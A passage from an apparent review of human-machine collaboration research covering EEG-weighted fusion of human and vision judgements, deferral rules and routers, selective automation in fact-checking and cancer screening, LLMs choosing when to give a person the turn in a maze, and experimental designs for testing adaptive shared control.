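Inattention could cause a worse problem. At very low scores, recall approaches 1, and so does the support for "not target". If an image without a button press gets a very low score, the software will therefore count a person's looking away as strong evidence that the image contains no target. Counting the missing response as "undecided" would be more sensible, but that would require a separate measure of attention.

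### What the human responses added

Marathe and colleagues compared dynamic belief fusion with two other methods, using data from the first five participants. One was Bayesian combination, and the other was a static version of Dempster's rule that used the same division of support for every score. They measured *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more targets with fewer false alarms. The averages over the five types of object were:

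| | Bayesian | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 0.263 | 0.222 | 0.309 |
| Vision + button | 0.284 | 0.229 | 0.322 |
| Vision + best EEG classifier | 0.268 | 0.209 | 0.320 |
| Vision + button + best EEG classifier | 0.284 | 0.216 | 0.324 |
| Vision + all three EEG classifiers | 0.262 | 0.207 | 0.305 |
| Vision + button + all three EEG classifiers | 0.284 | 0.209 | 0.303 |

The choice of method mattered more than the human input. Replacing the Bayesian method with the dynamic one raised the vision-only score by 0.046, while adding human responses to the dynamic method raised it by at most 0.015. A simulated perfect observer, who removed every box from images without a target, would have raised the score to 0.385. The real responses provided about a fifth of the possible improvement.

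EEG added almost nothing once the system had the button presses. The best classifier raised the score from 0.322 to 0.324, and one of the five people did worse with it. Button presses improved results for chairs for four of the five people, but worsened results for doors for four of them.

Using all three EEG classifiers lowered the dynamic score below that of vision alone. Marathe and colleagues conclude that at least one classifier provided more contradictory than useful information. Double-counting could also explain the drop, because all three classifiers used the same EEG recording and Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent. The result contradicts their claim that changing the set of detectors "can only further improve" the combination.

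A later analysis of 15 people gave stronger support for including human input. The four tasks ranged from detecting whether an image contained any target to identifying and locating a particular type of target. In every task, combining human and machine input with the dynamic method gave higher average precision than any other approach, and this held for 14 of the 15 people. With the Bayesian method, adding human responses gave worse results than computer vision alone.

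Marathe and colleagues used another common measure of accuracy for the two tasks that did not require a location, and on that measure the improvement over the vision programs alone was not statistically significant. The vision programs were also much weaker than current ones, so the human responses might add less today.

### Confident responses to the wrong thing

HIVE also tested whether EEG could measure confidence for each image. Seventeen participants looked for armed people in scenes of a desert city, shown at two images per second. The EEG classifier's confidence was the distance between its score and the threshold for calling an image a target.

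The classifier worked very well when every person in the images was armed. When the researchers added images of unarmed people, it misclassified 39 per cent of them as targets. Counting only its most confident results almost eliminated errors for armed people and empty scenes, but the error rate for unarmed people stayed high at every confidence level. The classifier may have been responding partly to the brain's reaction to anything rare, since both armed and unarmed people were rare in the sequence.

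Marathe and colleagues also found no significant difference in people's own performance between images with high and low EEG confidence. The measure could help sort brain responses, but this experiment gives no reason to use it to weight people's button presses.

Low confidence was still useful for deciding which images to check again. In a simulation, having the person relabel the 20 per cent of images with the lowest confidence reduced target-detection errors by 36 per cent. But the simulation assumed that people with unlimited time would always be right.

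### Teams with a misleading AI

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reaction times and brain signals could help when the same AI system misleads a whole team. Seventeen people watched a dim landscape from a virtual drone and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. A marker on the object turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. One AI responded instantly and was right 78 per cent of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

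After each answer, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers later simulated teams by combining the recorded answers in several ways. One method gave half of each person's vote to their own answer, weighted by reaction time, and half to the answer decoded from their EEG, weighted by the classifier's confidence. If someone answered "target" with a reaction-time weight of 0.8, and the classifier decoded "not target" with a confidence of 0.6, that person's vote added 0.4 to the team's total for "target" and 0.3 to the total for "not target". Other versions replaced reaction time with stated confidence or averaged the two.

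When the fast AI was wrong, individuals were right 50.2 per cent of the time. Teams of eight, with members weighted by reaction time, were right 74.1 per cent of the time, and adding brain signals raised this to 81.8 per cent. When the slow AI was wrong, individuals were right 61.1 per cent of the time. Adding brain signals raised the accuracy of teams of four from 85.9 to 92.8 per cent, but teams of eight reached 100 per cent without them.

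Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice caused "blind compliance", while delayed advice made people hesitate. Their software also selected different reaction times as useful for each AI. With the fast AI, it mostly kept trials in which people answered within 0.8 seconds. With the slow AI, it allowed 1.2 seconds or more, which they interpret as capturing the conflict between the person's view and the AI's.

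The published timings suggest a different explanation. The EEG segments ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, and the slow AI gave its opinion at least 0.9 seconds after the marker appeared. The EEG in this condition was therefore recorded before the advice, so it can't show a conflict with it. It may have been useful because the AI had not yet influenced the person. Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice might provide much of the same information without an EEG cap.

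The experiment also can't separate the effect of speed from that of reliability, because the fast AI was wrong more often. It is unclear why large teams did so well with the slow AI. If eight people are each right 61.1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an equal vote is right only about 73 per cent of the time. Weighting votes by reaction time would have to account for most of the remaining improvement.

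The researchers simulated more than 11.7 million team decisions, but these reused the answers of 17 people. With 150 objects per AI, the slow AI would have been wrong on only about 15 and the fast one on about 33. The software also chose the reaction-time limit and part of the session that worked best for each person. If it chose them using the same trials on which the researchers measured its accuracy, the brain-signal results are too optimistic.

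### Breaking tied votes

Stated confidence did better than brain signals in a related experiment without an AI adviser. In *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 23 people did a similar drone task and were right 94 per cent of the time in bright light and 78 per cent in dim light. This time, the classifier used EEG to estimate whether each person's answer was correct, and the software weighted that person's vote by the estimate.

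In dim light, the classifier was right 61.4 per cent of the time, significantly better than 50 per cent. But labelling every answer correct would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The classifier identified 65 per cent of the correct answers and 46 per cent of the wrong ones, so it provided only weak information about any one person.

This weak information could still help a large team. A majority vote of 16 people was already right 94 to 99 per cent of the time, so Baker and colleagues looked at votes that were tied or within one vote of a tie. In dim light, weighting these close votes by EEG gave the right answer 57 per cent of the time with two people and 88 per cent with 16. Unweighted votes were right about 50 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of all votes were that close, raising accuracy on them from 50 to 88 per cent would improve overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

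In bright light, EEG weighting reduced the accuracy of eight-person groups on close votes to about 10 per cent. An uninformative measure would have left it near 50 per cent, so the weights must have consistently favoured the wrong answer. The classifier had few bright-light errors to learn from and recognised only 12 per cent of them. A system used throughout the day would therefore need to detect when to turn the weighting off.

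Weighting votes by stated confidence gave the right answer in 99 per cent of the close votes with 16 people in dim light, and 94 per cent with eight people in bright light. Weighting by reaction time did poorly because giving faster people more weight favoured the wrong side in close votes. Faster answers were more accurate overall, but in close votes the correct answers took slightly longer, averaging 1.55 seconds compared with 1.47 for wrong ones.

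Baker and colleagues argue that EEG is still valuable because it is available before the person answers. Their analysis used EEG up to 0.1 seconds before each button press. In a live system, the time of the press would be unknown in advance, so the system would have to update its estimate continuously or stop at a fixed time. It would also have to wait for the person's vote before weighting it. It would mainly save the time people spend rating their confidence.

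### Asking people only about difficult images

Another design collects brain signals only when the model's prediction is uncertain. In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a vision model to decide whether an image contained a hidden object. The software made slightly and strongly altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. If the model's predictions for these versions differed, the image went to a person wearing an EEG cap.

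Eight people viewed one image per second without pressing a button. The combined system's balanced accuracy, which counts images with and without hidden objects equally, was on average 4.56 per cent higher than that of existing methods. Yang and colleagues contrast their system with a 2022 method by Cui and others for finding vehicles at night, which weighted human and machine evidence but needed a person to view every image. Yang and colleagues' design saves human effort, but without button presses they can't show that reading brain signals works better than asking people what they saw.

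### Does the measure fit the person?

A measure that predicts errors across a group may not work for every member. Marathe and colleagues compared people's rate of finding targets with the strength of their alpha waves, a slow rhythm in the EEG, over three-minute periods. Stronger alpha waves went with better performance in some people and worse performance in others. The link was strongest in people who performed worst overall. Applying the same rule to everyone would therefore give some people more weight as they became less reliable.

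Calibrating the system for each person could fix this if their pattern is stable, but the researchers had not yet tested whether it lasted from one day to the next. Even if it did, the measurement might be too slow to help, since a three-minute average can't show whether someone missed the image in front of them.

A better test would train the measure on one day and use it on another. It would then compare the full system with one that uses only the person's average accuracy and the difficulty of the task. If the full system does no better, the measure may only be detecting that the task is hard, which affects everyone.

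### Sensors outside the laboratory

The EEG experiments took place under favourable conditions. Participants sat still, and researchers manually removed signals caused by eye movements. In the experiment with misleading AI, Baker and colleagues excluded three of the 20 participants because of poor data or technical problems. Sessions took about 150 minutes, including preparation. Participants watched the drone's flight without controlling it, whereas a real pilot would be moving and dividing their attention.

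A system used in the field has to handle poor readings as they happen. If an electrode comes loose, the software should not treat the missing signal as evidence that the person is inattentive. It is usually safest to return to a weight based on the person's past accuracy. Designers should also report how often readings fail, because if a measure works only half the time, the system can use it to adjust the weight at most half the time.

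Collecting reaction times and confidence ratings takes much less equipment. But people in these experiments rated their confidence without competing for influence over a real team. If a higher rating gives someone more control, they may learn to exaggerate. A system can reduce that incentive by comparing each person's ratings with their results and giving less weight to ratings from people who usually rate their confidence too high.

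### Who can challenge a low weight?

People may accept losing influence because their past answers were wrong, but object to losing it because of a brain signal. They can't easily check the reading or know whether it reflects tiredness, stress or a badly fitted cap. The recordings may also reveal private information about their health. None of these experiments tested how people react when a system gives their answers less weight during real work.

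The objection is stronger when the analyst is accountable for the decision. A system that reduces the weight of their input, perhaps without their noticing, leaves them answerable for a result they did not fully control. Abbink's argument about drivers applies here too.

A less intrusive design could use signs of fatigue to suggest a break, show the image again or ask a colleague for a second opinion. The person's answer would keep its weight unless they agreed to change it. This is slower, and it won't work if there is only a second to act. But a false alarm would cause a short delay instead of overruling someone who was right.

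## Assigning whole cases to the person or the machine

Combining a person's judgement with a machine's usually requires both to examine every case. Giving each case to only one of them can save a lot of work, but the choice has to be made without seeing both answers.

### The deferral rule

If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is:

pass the case to the person if P(person is right) > P(model is right)

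The probability that the person is right and the probability that the model is right both refer to the case at hand, or at least to similar cases. For the model, Nalisnick and colleagues use the probability it assigns to its top answer. If a model gives a mole a 70 per cent chance of being harmless, and doctors are right about 80 per cent of similar moles, a doctor should decide. A designer who also wants to save the doctor's time can hand over a case only when the doctor's advantage reaches some minimum, such as 5 percentage points.

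The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the rule grew out of an older method called the *reject option*, in which the model gives no answer when its confidence is low and receives a fixed penalty each time. But people may find the same cases just as hard, and may be more useful on cases where the model is fairly confident but they are even more accurate. In 2018, Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed penalty with one that depends on how well the person does, an approach known as *learning to defer*.

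Suppose a clinic sees three kinds of scan:

| | Share of scans | Model is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| Blurred | 20% | 60% | 55% |
| Rare condition | 20% | 75% | 90% |

The model alone would be right 85.8 per cent of the time and the person alone 86.0 per cent. The deferral rule sends the person only the rare conditions, which raises accuracy to 88.8 per cent and leaves the person a fifth of the work. A reject rule that sent the person the fifth of scans where the model was least confident would send the blurred ones, and accuracy would be 84.8 per cent, worse than either alone. Sending the person both the blurred scans and the rare conditions gives 87.8 per cent, but takes the person twice as much work as the deferral rule.

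### Learning who is better at what

To learn the rule, software needs past cases that include both the correct answer and a person's answer. Some systems train the model first, then train a second one, the *router*, to estimate from each case whether the person will answer correctly. Most recent systems instead use a single neural network, with one output for each possible answer and an extra output for passing the case to the person. Such a network is hard to train by counting mistakes, because a small change to the network usually doesn't change the count. Much of the research has therefore looked for smoother measures that lead to the same rule.

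In online moderation, a model removes posts that are obviously prohibited, and people judge the ambiguous ones, where cultural context and common sense matter. This saves people work, but only after they have labelled the training cases, including the kinds that the model will later handle. Once the router is running, the company can't see how well people would judge the cases they no longer get. To notice any change in that, it would have to keep sending them a few of those cases at random.

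### What the router has to distinguish

Nalisnick and colleagues consider a router that sorts cases into groups and whose estimate of the person's accuracy is right on average within each group. They prove that this router makes the fewest possible mistakes if and only if its groups separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better.

In the clinic, suppose the router groups blurred scans with rare conditions and correctly estimates that the person is right 72.5 per cent of the time across the two. The model's confidence is 60 per cent for blurred scans, so the router passes them to the person, and 75 per cent for rare conditions, so the router leaves them with the model. Both decisions are wrong, even though the estimate is right on average.

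In this example, the model's confidence would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of scan. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the router this confidence as an input, whereas most systems estimate the person's accuracy from the case alone. The more specialised the person is, the more finely the router has to group cases. A router that could identify exactly when an expert would be right would contain much of what the expert knows, and the expert might no longer be needed.

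The theorem has a harsher consequence when the person uses information that the router doesn't have. Suppose a model reads 80 per cent of a group of similar scans correctly. The doctor also knows the patients' histories, and is right 95 per cent of the time in the half of cases where the history is revealing and 55 per cent of the time in the half where it is misleading. The router has only the scans, so it can estimate only the doctor's average accuracy, 75 per cent, and it gives every case to the model. Sending the doctor just the cases with revealing histories would raise overall accuracy to 87.5 per cent.

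More scans won't close that gap. The doctor could choose which cases to take, but would have to look at every patient's history first, which would reduce the saving.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that when a person and a machine each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no decision, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it nearly always follows the same party. So even with calibrated probabilities, a designer needs to know how the two parties' judgements relate on the cases in question.

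### Routers tested on recent models

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible benefit routers achieve in practice. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. They chose tasks that models found hard. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

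People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so a perfect router would score 78.0 per cent. The real routers compared the two parties' confidence, passed a question to a person when the model's confidence was low, or predicted separately whether each party would be right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they used the test results to pick the best router for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone.

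The main obstacle was that confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 68 per cent for Google's Gemini and 64 per cent for agreement among the people.

The perfect router's score also overstates what a real router could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If two parties each answered true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, a perfect router would score 75 per cent. Some of the 12.7 per cent is probably luck of this kind, which no router could identify in advance.

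People who saw the model's suggestions gave answers that were less useful for routing. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups that saw its three leading answers were right 20.6 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect. A router gains from people only on questions the model gets wrong, so lower accuracy on those questions matters even if people's overall accuracy hardly changes.

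A related test had slightly better results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI answers improved accuracy by 1.3 to 2.3 points on three sets of questions. Accuracy changed little where the AI was far ahead of the humans or where both did badly.

### A machine for the cases people hand over

In many situations no router assigns the cases, and people choose which cases to hand to the machine. A driver decides when to let the car drive, and a traveller decides whether an AI agent should book a flight. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how to design a machine for the cases people will choose to give it.

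In their model, the person and the machine see different facts. Someone using a shopping agent knows what they need and how urgently, while the agent knows the market. The person hands over a kind of purchase if the agent does better on it on average, and doesn't check the result. In a worked example, the person can distinguish four kinds of case and the machine can distinguish four others, with all 16 combinations equally likely. If the right answers are the highest prices worth paying, the example looks like this:

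| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the error. The person can't see which column applies, so they do best by paying the average of the row. This gives zero loss on purchase C but an average loss of 272 on each of the others. An agent designed to do well on all purchases pays the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. The person then keeps C and hands the rest to the agent, and the team's average loss is 54.5.

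Since purchase C never reaches the agent, it shouldn't affect the agent's design. Without that row, the column averages are 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the team's average loss falls to 5.3. But if the new agent had to make every purchase alone, its average loss would be 268, compared with 202 for the first agent.

Changing an agent's design changes which cases people hand over to it, which in turn changes which design is best. A company could release an agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process eventually stops improving the agent, but may do so before reaching the best design. In their simulations it often did quite well. Finding the best design is NP-hard in general, so likely to be impractical for large problems, though there are fast methods when the person or the machine observes only a few features.

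The model assumes that people know where the machine does better. A shopper who saw the agent offer 5.3 for something worth 40 might stop using it altogether. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this loss of trust for an AI that gives advice. In that paper's model, if the AI contradicts 30 per cent of people's confident judgements, they follow its advice only 70 per cent of the time when they are unsure.

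Their remedy is to switch between two AI models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained on the cases they find hard. This raised team accuracy by up to 9 per cent, but the tests only simulated how people would respond to the advice. Agreeing with people who are confidently wrong does no harm in the simulation, because it assumes they would have ignored any advice. With real people, agreement could do harm by making them surer of a mistake they might otherwise have checked.

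### Checking facts with GPT-4o

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared routing with assistance in a large experiment. They revised the paper in August 2026 to cover a newer model. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities using the known answers.

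The study is built around a function V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that the statement is true. If the machine decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below, so its accuracy is max(x, 1 − x). People who used the probability perfectly would never do worse than this, because they could always give the AI's answer.

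In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent for the AI alone. But people did better on statements where the AI was unsure, and worse where it was confident. Three statements illustrate the choice:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Machine decides | Person decides after seeing the probability | Better choice |
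|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Machine |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Machine |

Giving all three to the person would give an average accuracy of 72.0 per cent, and giving all three to the machine would give 71.3 per cent. Giving each to whichever is more accurate on it would raise the average to 73.7 per cent. On the full curve, the machine should decide when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and a person should decide in between.

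Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the designer chose which cases to show them. This lets them predict the accuracy of many different policies from one curve, without trying each one. The second stage, in September 2024, tested five such predictions on new participants, who each received eight statements under every policy:

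| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
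| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

In the policies without AI assistance, people were still told what share of the statements they would see were true.

Letting the machine decide some cases and people decide the rest with the AI's help was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with that help, and 1.6 points more accurate than having the machine decide every case. But the AI's help to people contributed only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It was valuable only when people had to decide every case, where it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points.

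People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they judged everything with the AI's help. Selective automation cut the average, which includes statements the machine decided, to 20 seconds with assistance and 16 without it. An organisation that is free to automate could therefore leave out the assistance and save some time with almost no loss of accuracy.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. If so, accuracy doesn't depend only on the probability shown, but the error was too small to change which policy was best.

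### Why assistance added so little

When the AI is unsure, people gain little from knowing its exact probability, because V(x) is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69. When the AI is confident, its probability is informative, but people give it too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they found out themselves. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They hadn't planned this analysis before the experiment, and it relies on more assumptions than the comparison of policies does.

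Seeing a confident AI rating also made people try less hard. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating was completely uncertain. The chance that their own evidence alone would lead to the right answer fell by only 0.1 points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested blending, using software to combine people's stated probabilities with the AI's in the most accurate way they could find. This scored 75.3 per cent, hardly better than the 74.9 per cent from selective automation, even though a person had to judge every statement. But those people had already seen the AI's probability. Collecting their answers before showing it to them, as voting methods do, might have preserved more independent evidence.

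### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, but much better ones now exist. In the 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 5,000 of the statements and used the original V(x) to predict how people would do with its probabilities:

| | Machine alone | People decide everything with AI help | Best routing | Share passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
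| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people are still assigned about one statement in seven, but the benefit of involving them shrinks from more than 2 points to less than half a point. Most of the statements they are assigned are near the edge of the range, where the person and the machine are almost equally accurate. If people decided every statement, accuracy would now be more than 3 points lower than if Sol decided alone.

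Even the small remaining benefit may be an overestimate, because no new participants took part. The people in 2024 could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so some statements that were difficult for GPT-4o were easy for people to look up. Statements that are still difficult for a model with web search are probably harder for people too.

Errors in the reference answers also complicate the comparison. The researchers checked 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the reference answer and found that the reference was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy may therefore be well above 86 per cent, which would leave even fewer errors for people to correct.

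The amount of work worth giving to people therefore depends heavily on the model, as does the value of assistance when people must decide everything. The finding that assistance adds little to selective automation is more likely to last, since the total benefit of involving people with Sol is already under half a point. But this applies to statements that a machine can check against public sources, and is weak evidence about work where people have private information.

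### Radiologists and cancer screening

Doctors often do have such information. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues, professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and patients' clinical histories. The histories improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did so only in some cases. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist. This resembles the result for fact-checking, but the reason was different.

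Agarwal and colleagues compare radiologists and fact-checkers by estimating the weight each group gave to the AI's evidence and to its own, where 1 is the right weight if the two sources are independent. Radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.87, while fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. If the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds of a disease by 9, radiologists multiplied them by 9^0.26, or about 1.8. Fact-checkers given equally strong evidence would have multiplied the odds by about 5.8.

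The radiologists therefore erred mainly by neglecting the AI, and the fact-checkers by trusting themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. Radiologists may also respond differently to today's more accurate systems. The experiment doesn't show how much of their neglect was due to the particular AI they used.

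The MASAI trial tested AI in real breast screening clinics in Sweden, enrolling about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Radiologists normally read every mammogram twice. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and only the riskiest got two readings. According to results published in 2025, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group also needed 44 per cent fewer readings.

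The trial shows that routing can save specialists a great deal of work without reducing the number of cancers found. However, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software allocated only second readings, not whole cases. The radiologists also saw the software's scores and marks, so the trial can't show whether the extra cancers were detected because of the routing or the assistance.

A 2023 study by Dvijotham and colleagues came closer to the deferral rule. Their system, CoDoC, learned when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. On past UK screening records, it reduced false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. But the study used decisions clinicians had already made, and they might have become slower or more suspicious if they had received only the difficult cases.

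Few experiments in any field test dividing whole cases between a person and a machine. The best-known review, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that only a small subset of the experiments delegated decisions in a structured way.

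The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence about assistance. It gives a reason to try routing but doesn't test it. It also predates the current models. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, assistance would lead to losses more often, unless people have become better at using the AI's advice.

### Who should act next?

In a task with many steps, someone must repeatedly decide who acts next, and each choice affects the later ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, gave this decision to a language model. The model and a person each had a marker in the same small maze, and the task ended when either marker reached the target. At each turn, the model could move its own marker or give the person the turn, with or without suggesting a direction.

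The markers' starting positions determined who had the advantage. The closer one was always five moves from the target, and the other was seven moves away unless they started level. The table shows how often each model gave the first move to the person, and how many mazes it completed when working alone:

| | AI closer | Equal distance | Person closer | Completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
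| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 98% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 22% |

The three capable models mostly involved the person when it was useful, while Command R, released in 2024, did so largely regardless of who was closer. Command R gave the person the first move in about 43 per cent of games and Sol in about 28 per cent, but Sol chose much better moments, so counting how often an AI asks for help can be misleading.

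Even the best models kept the first move for themselves in 17.5 per cent of the games where the person was closer. This did little harm, because they could still reach the target alone in seven turns, within the limit of ten. Qwen and Sol completed every game, so their success rates alone would not have shown these poor choices.

Four of the researchers played all the human parts, and only four models took part, so the results may not apply to other people or tasks. The models could also see the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own marker. No model gave away the first move without suggesting a direction, so the models were allocating the next move while keeping most of the judgement about where to go.

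The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use an advantage it can work out from a map. Nalisnick and colleagues' theorem concerns the harder case, in which the person has information the router lacks. A maze with a closed passage that only the person knew about would test whether a model can identify when to leave the choice of direction, as well as the move, to the person.

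## Testing a combined system

An adaptive weight needs extra sensors, estimates and settings, any of which can go wrong, so a designer should check that changing the weight improves the results. An adaptive system may do well only because its machine is good, or because it gives the machine more control on average than the system it is compared with.

### Five versions of one system

A suitable experiment has five versions, or *arms*:

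| Arm | Weight (w) | What comparing it with the adaptive weight shows |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | Whether the machine's help is useful |
| Machine alone | 0 | Whether the person's involvement is useful |
| Fixed weight | Constant | Whether it helps to change the weight |
| Hard switch | Either 0 or 1 | Whether weights in between are useful |
| Adaptive weight | Varies between 0 and 1 | |

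All five arms need the same sensors, planner and controls. Zhou and colleagues' joystick experiments met this requirement, as did the test-track comparison of shared and traded control. If the adaptive arm also had a better planner, nobody could tell which change had helped.

An adaptive system should be compared with the person alone, the machine alone and a blend that uses a fixed weight. Suppose the person alone succeeds in 70 per cent of runs, the machine alone in 90 per cent and the adaptive system in 85 per cent. The adaptive system is 15 points better than the person, but the machine alone is better still. If the adaptive system scored 95 per cent, it would show complementarity because it would beat both, but a fixed weight might also score 95.

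The fixed weight therefore has to be well chosen. If the adaptive rule gives the person an average share of 0.3 and the fixed weight is 0.5, the adaptive arm may perform better only because the machine has more control. Researchers can find the best fixed weight in a pilot study, then test it on new participants, much as the two-stage fact-checking experiment did with its predictions. For a stricter check, they could add an arm that replays the weights from another participant's adaptive run. The weight would then change as often and by as much as it does under the adaptive rule, but at moments unrelated to what is happening in the task. If this arm did as well as the adaptive one, the timing of the changes would not matter.

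The hard switch should use the same measurement as the adaptive weight, for example by giving the person full control whenever the adaptive rule would set w above 0.5. Otherwise the comparison would also test two ways of judging the situation.

### What to vary

Good results in routine work say little about what happens when the person or the machine makes a mistake. With a robot arm that helps someone pick up a cup, researchers could create these conditions:

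| Condition | What the researchers arrange |
|---|---|
| Routine work | The machine recognises the right cup and moves towards it |
| Silent machine failure | The machine's guidance stops or drifts without a warning |
| Confident machine error | The software is 95 per cent sure of the wrong cup |
| Human inattention | The person also has to search for symbols on a second screen |
| Conflicting goals | The person has instructions to take a longer route than the machine prefers |

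Researchers should report each condition separately, because a rule that helps in one can do harm in another. For instance, weighting the machine's input by its confidence gives the machine more control when it is confidently wrong.

An overall average should also reflect how often each condition occurs in real use. Suppose the adaptive weight adds 1 second to routine runs but saves 20 seconds when the machine fails. If the machine fails in a fifth of the test runs, the adaptive weight saves an average of 3.2 seconds per run. If it fails once in 100 runs in real use, the adaptive weight lengthens the average run by about 0.8 seconds.

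### What to record

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recorded many of the relevant measures in a driving simulator. They had 24 people steer past slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each person drove once manually, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. Both automated modes used the same simple automation, which silently steered towards a motorcyclist once in every run.

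To measure opposed inputs, George and colleagues multiplied the driver's torque by the motor's whenever the two pushed in opposite directions. Opposing torques of 2 and 3 newton-metres, for example, scored 6. They measured effort by the driver's largest torque and by how often the steering changed direction. They also recorded reaction times and the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist. After each automated run, drivers rated their trust, control and sense of responsibility, among other things, from 1 to 10.

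With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision than with traded control. The amount of opposed torque did not differ clearly between the modes. The difference in reaction times is hard to interpret because the software detected reactions differently in each mode. Under traded control, it detected a reaction when authority passed to the driver. Under shared control, it detected one when the driver's torque began to oppose the motor's, which might have happened even if the driver was only holding the wheel still.

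The ratings were a poor substitute for these measurements. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, but the data confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car when there was more opposed torque. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control. The car followed a pre-recorded path and could not adapt to anyone, so a high rating for feeling understood is weak evidence that an adaptive weight has responded to the person's intentions.

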